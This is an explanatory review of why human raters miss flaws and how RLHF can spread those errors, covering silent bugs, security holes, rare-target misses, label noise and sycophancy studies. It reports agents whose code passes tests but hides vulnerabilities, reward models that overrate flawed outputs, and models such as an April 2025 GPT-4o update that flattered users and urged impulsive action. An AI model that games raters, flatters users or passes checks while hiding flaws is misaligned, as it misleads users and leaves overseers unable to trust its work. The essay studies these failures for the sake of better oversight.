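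People fixed some silent defects far less often than others. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Average confidence was 4.5 in the first task and 4.1 in the second, so it barely reflected how much harder the second error was to find.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so we can't conclude that those who missed it would have found it with another five minutes. Participants also spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes against 6.1) but caught far fewer defects in it.

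More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

### The check nobody ran

Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, so few of the misses came from doing nothing. The researchers' records show how far people got in the 43 tasks where the defect remained:

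| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Ran general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover 34 of the 43 tasks, participants never ran anything that could have exposed the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund shows that the balance isn't zero, but the program appears to work for someone who only reruns the supplied example. The true gap between the defective program and a correct one is large, but the perceived gap stays at zero until the rater thinks of the right test.

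The improvement in the second round fits this explanation. Participants ran extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but the share who produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share who recognised it rose from 31% to 54%. Between rounds, they had seen the results of their first three programs, and one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. Raters who never find out what they missed can't learn from it in this way.

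A visible defect had no lasting effect on how often participants fixed silent ones. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible one and 40% of those that came after. They fixed more when the silent defect came immediately after the visible one (12 of 24) than when a correct program came in between (1 of 11), but the second group had only six people.

All of these defects were ordinary bugs, not safety failures. The detection rates don't carry over to safety, since they varied from 8% to 75% even among these six bugs. Still, raters probably miss some safety failures for the same reason they missed these bugs. If an agent leaves a password in a program or skips a permission check, the program can still do everything the user asked for, and a rater who tests only that will approve it. Safety failures might get more scrutiny because more is at stake, and one participant said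 they would have checked a serious task more carefully. But participants knew that the checks were incomplete, and a third of their tasks contained a silent defect, which should have made them more suspicious than a rater would normally be.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked the work of a computer-operating agent also missed small errors with large consequences when they read its step-by-step log. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

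### Security holes

Security holes resemble safety failures more than billing errors do, because the software works normally until someone attacks it. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Both versions of the program failed to check what users typed in. One let an attacker insert database commands, a well-known attack called SQL injection, and the other let a user gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

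Much the same fix would work for both, but participants were far more likely to notice the textbook attack. The researchers then warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Many who had missed it now found it, but 60 of the 146 participants still couldn't.

Reviewers seem to have missed the flaw for two reasons. Some could recognise it but weren't looking for it. To others, the flawed code apparently looked no more suspicious than sound code, even when they knew something was wrong.

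A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested the first reason directly. The researchers told 150 reviewers to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests. The code used a weak encryption method and revealed sensitive information in an error message. Reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those who were not. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

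Every reviewer in this experiment saw flawed code, so we can't tell from the detection rates whether the instruction made them better at distinguishing flawed code from sound code or just more inclined to object. Either way, a rater choosing the more helpful of two programs is in much the same position as the reviewers who didn't get the instruction.

Such flaws occur in AI-written code without anyone planting them. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on security tasks and confirmed 170 vulnerabilities among 1,030 results, all in code that had passed the available functional checks. In one case, the agent had to stop attackers from running their own commands through a program. The agent limited the input length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The program passed because the tests used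 only harmless inputs.

We can't treat 170 out of 1,030 as a typical rate, because the researchers chose tasks that would reveal many kinds of failure. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may make fewer of these mistakes. The reviewer that failed to stop the flaws in some of the systems was another AI role, not a person.

The 36 cases in which the agent had added a weak defence are especially relevant to comparisons. On the researchers' scoring system, these had a higher average risk of exploitation than the cases in which the agent had left out a defence or introduced a new flaw. A rater might reasonably prefer a program with a weak defence to one with none. But a rater could also easily prefer a long, useless filter to a short, correct fix, and would then judge the less secure program to be the better one.

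### Why an accurate rater may ignore rare flaws

At least a third of the material people saw in these experiments contained flaws. Serious flaws are probably much rarer in ordinary rating work, and signal detection theory predicts that rarity alone can make people miss them.

Suppose a rater's d′, the distance between the average suspicion caused by flawed answers and the average caused by sound ones, is 1.5. With a neutral threshold halfway between the two averages, at 0.75, the rater catches 77% of flawed answers and objects to 23% of sound ones.

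Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are flawed. The rater with the neutral threshold catches 77 of them but also raises about 2,240 false alarms. To make as few errors as possible, the rater should object only if an answer is more likely to be flawed than sound. Sound answers outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1, so the level of suspicion has to be at least 99 times as common among flawed answers as among sound ones. For bell-shaped curves of equal width, this gives

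threshold = d′/2 + ln(99)/d′ = 0.75 + 3.06 = 3.81

where ln is the natural logarithm. Few flawed answers cause that much suspicion:

| Share of answers that are flawed | Threshold with fewest errors | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.81 | 1% | under 0.01% |

In the last row, the rater is right 99% of the time but catches one in 100 flawed answers. Someone who approved everything would be right almost as often. Judging raters by their overall accuracy, or by how often they agree with other raters, therefore gives them a reason to stop objecting.

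The best threshold changes if some errors do more harm than others. If missing a flaw does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the two factors of 99 cancel out and the neutral threshold is best again. But a rater has no reason to use that threshold unless someone explains how much worse a missed flaw is.

The rarity of flaws still matters when a rater has to pick one of two answers and can't just object. A suspicion level of 1.5, the average for flawed answers, is about three times as common among flawed answers as among sound ones. If 1% of answers are flawed, a rater who reasons correctly will put the chance that an answer with this suspicion level is flawed at only about 3%. That may not be enough to make the rater choose a clumsier answer instead.

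### Experiments on rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly in visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

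People don't seem to raise their threshold far enough to minimize errors. Assuming the false-alarm rate was also 7% when targets were common, d′ was about 3. The threshold that minimizes errors would then miss 53% of targets when targets appear 1% of the time, but people missed only 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

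Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher who studied the problem in a hospital suggests that about half of the cancers missed in breast screening may be missed because such cancers are rare.

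People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a search game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise.

A stricter threshold may not fully explain the misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of them to lapses of attention. The two explanations are hard to separate. If people whose minds wander usually answer "nothing there", they will report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, which looks partly like a stricter threshold.

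Caruso and colleagues combined experiments that used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. None tested people who review written content, so applying the results to raters is an extrapolation.

The effect may be weaker for raters, because they seldom learn whether they were right. The threshold shifted more when people got this feedback after each image, because it constantly reminded them that targets were rare. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the threshold moved the other way, and they began to count milder cases as members of the rare category. Raters who rarely see a harmful answer might similarly start to object to borderline ones. They would then raise more false alarms about answers that look slightly harmful but would still miss a flaw that doesn't show.

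### Missing a harm or disagreeing about it

Anyone who understood the flaws discussed so far would agree that they were flaws. With harmful content, raters sometimes miss a flaw because they lack a fact, but they can also know all the facts and still disagree. Suppose someone with a cold asks how many paracetamol tablets they can take in a day, and an answer gives the correct maximum but doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so taking both could cause an overdose. A rater who doesn't know this has missed a harm, and would probably change the rating after learning about it. But if a healthy adult asks how to fast for five days, two doctors who know the same risks may disagree about whether a chatbot should help. More facts won't settle that, and the developer has to choose a standard before either doctor can be wrong.

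*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings reflect neither knowledge nor values. It examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which people read requests to an AI system and rated from 0 to 100 how harmful a helpful, accurate answer would be. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to increase a nuclear reactor's power while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

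Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Both ratings in a pair came from the same person, so a difference in values between raters can't explain the gap, and one of the ratings was presumably a mistake by that person's own standard. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

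Other inconsistent ratings are harder to call mistakes. In PRISM, a second dataset, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have weighed those impressions differently each time. Another person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. How a chatbot returns a greeting has few consequences, so this inconsistency matters far less than the one about the reactor.

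Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. The researchers measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If that pattern is general, inconsistency makes harmful requests look more acceptable rather than canceling out.

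The measure itself may produce part of the pattern. It counts a person who rates every request about self-harm close to 100 as consistent on that theme, but may not count someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones. Comparing each person with their own random sets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. In the simulated panels of five described in their appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels contained only consistent raters, and for 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

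Even 11% is a lot for safety data, but without gold labels we can't tell which verdicts were right. The consistent raters may have noticed more harms, or they may just have been stricter. The paper also leaves open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would produce a better reward model.

Asking raters to judge the same thing twice can expose mistakes like the one about the reactor, but not harms they don't know about, such as the paracetamol in cold remedies.

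## Do rater errors cancel out in training?

Random errors mostly cancel out in training, although they increase the number of comparisons needed. Rater bias doesn't cancel out, because the reward model learns it as part of what makes an output good. Further training then produces more of whatever the reward model overrates, so a rare flaw can become common.

### What random errors cost

Suppose 73% of raters prefer the better of two outputs, and a software bug then reverses 20% of the labels at random. The better output still wins about 64% of the time. In general, if raters choose the better output with probability p and a share e of the labels flips at random, the better output wins with probability

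(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The flips shrink the better output's lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, but they can't reverse it unless more than half the labels flip. Under Lee's rule of thumb, the number of labels needed to detect the lead therefore rises by 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
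| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

For a 73% preference, this means about 137 judgements instead of 49 if a fifth of the labels flip.

Random flips also shrink the differences between scores. If 20% of labels are flipped, even the best output wins only 80% of the time, so a reward model fitted to a single pair with the plain logistic formula gives the two outputs a score difference of at most 1.39. True gaps of 1, 2 and 5 noise scales become score differences of 0.57, 0.99 and 1.36. The order is still right, but a terrible answer scores only slightly below a mediocre one. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers in their model, which corrects this if the assumed rate is about right.

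In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how much noise training can tolerate. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations, and treated a larger model's scores as the true quality. They then added errors to the comparisons in three ways: flipping labels at random, using the logistic formula, and adding normally distributed errors to the scores.

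Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting version more than half the time. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by another ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula also predicts that damage will accelerate as the error rate nears 50%.

At the same error rate, the three kinds of error did similar harm. This seems to count against the near-tie view, because logistic errors fall mostly on close pairs and random flips don't. But a win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, so it can't show how much each kind of error lowered quality. None of the three consistently favours a feature such as length, so the experiment also doesn't show how much harm such a bias would do.

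### Why more data doesn't remove a bias

The rater in the psychophysics table with a bias of 2 towards the worse output picks that output 73% of the time when it is worse by 1. A developer can estimate this share to within about nine points with 100 labels, and to within about one point with 10,000. More labels only bring the estimate closer to 73%, so the reward model learns that the worse output is better by 1.

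The reward model can also learn which feature the raters favour, because it is trained on the outputs as well as the labels. It will then reward that feature wherever it appears.

A bias can also survive when only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under psychological strain may come to favour emotionally validating answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of labels come from such raters, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the score difference. Nobody has yet measured whether strain affects raters this way.

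Raters who work under the same conditions also give less independent information. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

### From 1% of outputs to 36%

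When developers train a language model to raise its reward, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, each output's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward ÷ penalty)

where "penalty" is the weight the developer gives to drift. Suppose 1% of a model's recipes contain a hidden flaw, and the reward model scores them 1 unit above sound recipes because the dangerous method looks simpler. With a penalty of 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a flawed recipe by e⁴, or about 55. Their share becomes

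(0.01 × 54.6) ÷ (0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99) = 36%

The result depends heavily on both the penalty and the size of the overrating:

| Penalty | Overrated by 0.12 | Overrated by 0.5 | Overrated by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 60% | 99.6% |

If each flawed recipe is really 5 units worse than a sound one, the rise in the share of flawed recipes from 1% to 36% increases the average loss per recipe from 0.05 to about 1.8.

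The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model stays fixed, and that the scores of flawed and sound recipes have the same spread. Real training often stops short of the optimum. Developers may also collect new comparisons during training, though this helps only if raters can see the flaw.

Training spreads a flaw only if the flaw comes with something raters like. If raters miss the flaw and like flawed and sound recipes equally, the share of flawed recipes stays at 1%. If raters noticed the flaw and scored those recipes 1 unit lower, training would cut the share to about 0.02%.

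### Agreement with a false belief

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Their first theorem gives the exact change in any behaviour as the covariance between that behaviour and an output's weight, exp(reward ÷ penalty), divided by the average weight, both calculated over the starting model's outputs. Sycophancy therefore increases if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than answers that correct the user.

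When an answer either has a behaviour or lacks it, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between answers with the behaviour and answers without it, where p is the starting share of answers with the behaviour. In the recipe example, the change is 0.01 × 0.99 × (54.6 − 1) ÷ 1.54, or about 35 percentage points. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost never endorses a false belief will change little under moderate pressure.

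When the penalty is large, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When it is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. The correcting answers all score 0. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score −0.5 and 5% score +2, for an average of about −0.4. With a penalty of 1, training reduces the share of agreeing answers slightly, to 49%. With a penalty of 0.25, training raises it to 99%.

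Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward to the raters. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can produce this gap. If raters' choices fit the reward model's formula, agreement has a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, is positive.

Even if most raters favour agreement on most pairs, the reward model may not score agreement higher. If raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 on nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction by 95 to 5 on the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11 and the reward model scores correction higher. A few comparisons that raters judge clearly and correctly can thus outweigh many mild errors. If the choices don't fit the formula exactly, the bias must also exceed a margin that depends on the reward model's error.

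To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief or an unjustified challenge to factual questions. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. They didn't trace the scores back to individual raters, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the problem began with human comparisons.

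Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that stops sycophancy from increasing is the penalty times the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' average weights. For the recipes, this is 0.25 × ln(54.6) = 1, which is the amount by which the reward model overrates the flaw. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training. The correction also requires a way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and developers can't apply it to a flaw nobody knows about.

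### Very large errors in the reward

The penalty for drift is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases.

Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³. One output in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000. If a model produced such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average reward would rise by about 10 or more, while its drift, measured by KL divergence, would be only about 0.15. If it instead produced outputs overrated by more than a million once in every 100,000 answers, its average reward would rise by at least as much, with a drift of only about 0.0003. In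 both cases, nearly all the answers would be no better than before.

If the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 is so improbable that a model would have to drift by about 5,000 to make one that large in 1% of its answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed errors like these, relaxing the penalty leads to ever better outputs, provided that quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of quality.

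In tests, the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for text with unusually high scores didn't find an easy way to exploit the models, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible text. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Even if the errors are heavy-tailed, the theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, and training may not find them.

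The assumption that errors are independent of quality is the less well supported one. In experiments from 2023, real quality eventually fell as a language model was trained harder against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were related to quality, as happens when a flaw makes an answer more attractive.

Errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes random errors on middling outputs and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling outputs whose scores were raised by random error, so selecting more strongly for high scores doesn't lead to excellent outputs.

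### Experiments with patterned errors

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random flips with errors that depended on what the rater saw. Simulated robots learned to walk or run from a program's comparisons of their movements, and the researchers made 10% to 40% of the comparisons wrong. These were the average results at 40%, where higher is better:

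| Which comparisons were wrong | Two-legged walker | Running "cheetah" | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 120 | 309 | 102 |
| Those between similar movements | 360 | 270 | 89 |
| Those the reward model scored as close | 113 | 2 | 120 |
| A mixture of the last two criteria | 170 | 0 | 91 |

Errors on similar movements did less harm than random errors to the two-legged walker, as the near-tie view predicts, but not to the other robots. Results varied a lot among the five runs behind each average. Errors on pairs that the reward model scored as close almost entirely stopped the cheetah from learning. This doesn't contradict the argument that guessing on near-ties does little harm, because the program got every such pair wrong, while a guessing rater gets about half of them right. The training method also tried to filter out bad labels, so some patterns of error may have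 done more harm because the filter missed them.

The clearest case of learning despite many errors came from a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. A small AI model that compared images of the pole was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet the cart learned fairly well, scoring −201 (closer to zero is better). With random errors at the same rate, it failed, scoring −2,237. The AI model made most of its mistakes on images that looked alike, so the reward model still learned to penalise a badly tilted pole. But a larger AI model with 7% errors led to a score of −158, compared with −22 for random errors at that rate. That comparison comes from a single run and is weak evidence, but it doesn't support a general rule that non-random errors do less harm than random ones.

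Near-ties can also matter more early in training than later. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), an AI judge compared attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The system trained on these comparisons landed in 27% of its attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons were always right. Early on, nearly every comparison was between two crashes, so the system had to learn from which crash was less bad. Its shortfall tracked the judge's accuracy on these near-tied failures.

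In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) made the probability of a wrong label depend on features such as answer length, then trained language models to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On one dataset, reversing 40% of the labels cut a standard method's accuracy from 98.9% to 58.6%, while the researchers' own method stayed at 98.8%. Their method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusts for it. If it estimates that a label is more likely wrong than right, it can learn from the opposite choice.

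That is impressive, but the researchers created the errors with a simple formula that partly matched the one their method used to find them. On the same dataset without added errors, answers from models trained with their method had a win rate of 88.7%, only slightly above the 87.0% for the standard method. The method also relies on the language model first learning the right pattern from the other labels. If raters nearly always miss a certain flaw, there may be no such pattern to learn.

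### Will a model learn the mistake or see past it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts raters' answers as well as possible must therefore predict their mistakes too. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill the raters. The experiments here can test only his claim that models learn the mistakes.

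The invented set of 1,000 comparisons shows why rater errors might not cancel out. On most pairs, "raters prefer safe recipes" and "raters prefer recipes that look safe to them" predict the same choices. They differ on the 30 pairs with hidden flaws, where raters pick the flawed output about 18 times. If raters preferred safe recipes and erred only as often as they do on large gaps they can see, we would expect about two wrong choices. The labels fit the second explanation better, and a larger dataset would strengthen the evidence for it.

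The main reply is that a model trained on comparisons people judge well may generalise correctly to those they judge badly. For instance, a language model may already know about botulism, and it could learn that people want safe advice by training on easy comparisons. This is more likely to work if the developer leaves the misleading bean comparisons out of the training data.

The reply gets some support from studies of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher) and often outperforms it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites the original 2023 result, in which a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level model and closed a substantial part of the gap between them. The improvement can be very large in simple neural networks. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic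 Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's, though in other conditions the student doesn't improve at all.

However, theory also explains why the student might keep a rater's bias. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that students that learn linearly inherit the errors they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student inherits a small error in full if it matches a pattern the student can learn. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that students filter out some of a teacher's noise but can't overcome its blind spots.

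These results make both sides' predictions more precise. A student should easily learn regular errors like those Yudkowsky describes, whereas irregular ones may disappear. Human errors could be especially easy for language models to learn because the models are trained on so much human writing, including its misconceptions, so a weak model's mistakes may be a poor substitute for a rater's. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that strong models trained on weak labels still do worse than those trained on correct labels. Earlier work it cites found that confidently wrong labels can badly disrupt learning when the new task differs from the training data.

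Studies of easy-to-hard generalisation also have mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from thousands of AI models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. The researchers then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes it made the model's results worse.

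The experiment didn't use reward models, though, and Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which reward models did generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard often differ from those that are hard for AI models. Comparing the bean recipes may be difficult for a rater and easy for a model, so comparisons that differ in difficulty for people may not differ for the model.

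A developer can't find out which kind of generalisation has occurred by looking at more unlabelled outputs. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers give identical labels but the student improves in one and gets worse in the other. A developer could tell these cases apart with gold labels, but not with any amount of unlabelled data. The number of gold labels needed to choose among several teachers depends mainly on how many teachers there are and what the developer already knows about them, not on the size of the student.

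## Which model behaviours go uncorrected?

Human feedback will probably correct faults that raters notice, dislike and see often, such as rudeness, needless refusals and broken formatting. Faults that raters don't notice will probably stay about as common as before. Faults that make an answer more pleasing will probably become more common, because training favours whatever the reward model scores too highly.

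Rare faults should also survive because few comparisons reveal them. The reward model learns about a fault only from pairs in which one output has the fault and the other doesn't. If one output in ten is rude, about 1,800 of 10,000 pairs contain exactly one rude output. If one output in a thousand contains a dangerous instruction, only about 20 pairs do. Even if raters caught all 20, the reward model would have little to learn from.

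A fault can survive training for reasons other than rater error. The developer may never have collected prompts that bring it out, or it may come from an automatic reward that involves no human. Mistaken choices in the comparison data suggest rater error, while a lack of relevant comparisons suggests a gap in the prompts. If the fault also appears in models trained without raters, something other than rater error must be able to cause it.

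### Which faults lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much different kinds of error affect people's overall ratings of a text. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and people also agreed less about whether a text contained one.

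The four rarest kinds of error, including harmful content, each occurred in less than 1% of texts and had no measurable effect on the score. This fits the prediction about rare faults, but the researchers used lasso regression, which sets weak effects to exactly zero. If they used its standard version, an error in 1% of texts had to lower the average score by about a full point to register. Raters may therefore have cared about harmful content even though the analysis found no effect. A reward model would have similar trouble learning from so few examples.

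Even a fault that raters can see can go uncorrected if the developer has another goal. When the researchers asked Llama 2's chat model how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal and gave no recipe. Raters dislike refusals, but Meta had trained a separate reward model for safety, which probably explains the caution.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the best-studied fault that pleases people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features and estimated how much each one affected the rater's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points,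 and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

The researchers then asked crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, to choose between an answer that endorsed a misconception and one that corrected and explained it. They usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They weren't the user in the conversation, so flattery probably doesn't explain their mistakes. More likely, they couldn't tell which answer was true.

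To measure the effect of a reward model's errors, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers to each prompt. With the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements, the chosen answer was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always favoured the truth.

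Assistants at the time backed down easily when users challenged them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users questioned its correct answers. Raters can't be the only cause of this sycophancy, though, because Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms then increased during reinforcement learning.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) give the main evidence against blaming raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. They used an AI grader to judge users' claims and how strongly each answer supported them. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which raters chose the more supportive answer minus the share in which they chose the less supportive one.

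| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user is right, though Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured support for invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's voters do, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged from the user's point of view, and they showed only a slight preference for agreement.

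A weak preference can still have a large effect. Excluding ties, raters in Anthropic's data chose the more supportive answer 59% of the time. Suppose supportiveness alone caused this, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is 0.25. Ideal training would then raise supportive answers from 20% of outputs to about half. A model might also learn to agree with users because it was rewarded for doing so when they were right, and then agree with users who are wrong.

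Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of inappropriate agreement that don't involve human raters. Adding a user's profile just before the question raised it by seven points across 14 models. In a small model trained by an AI judge, instructions that stressed values such as empathy raised it by three points compared with instructions that played those values down.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

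Before the launch, a small group of users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

Users who give a thumbs-up rate a single answer, without seeing a more balanced one to compare it with. One flattering reply may also seem merely friendly, but someone who reads dozens can see a pattern of flattery. That could be why experienced testers noticed something that the users' ratings didn't show.

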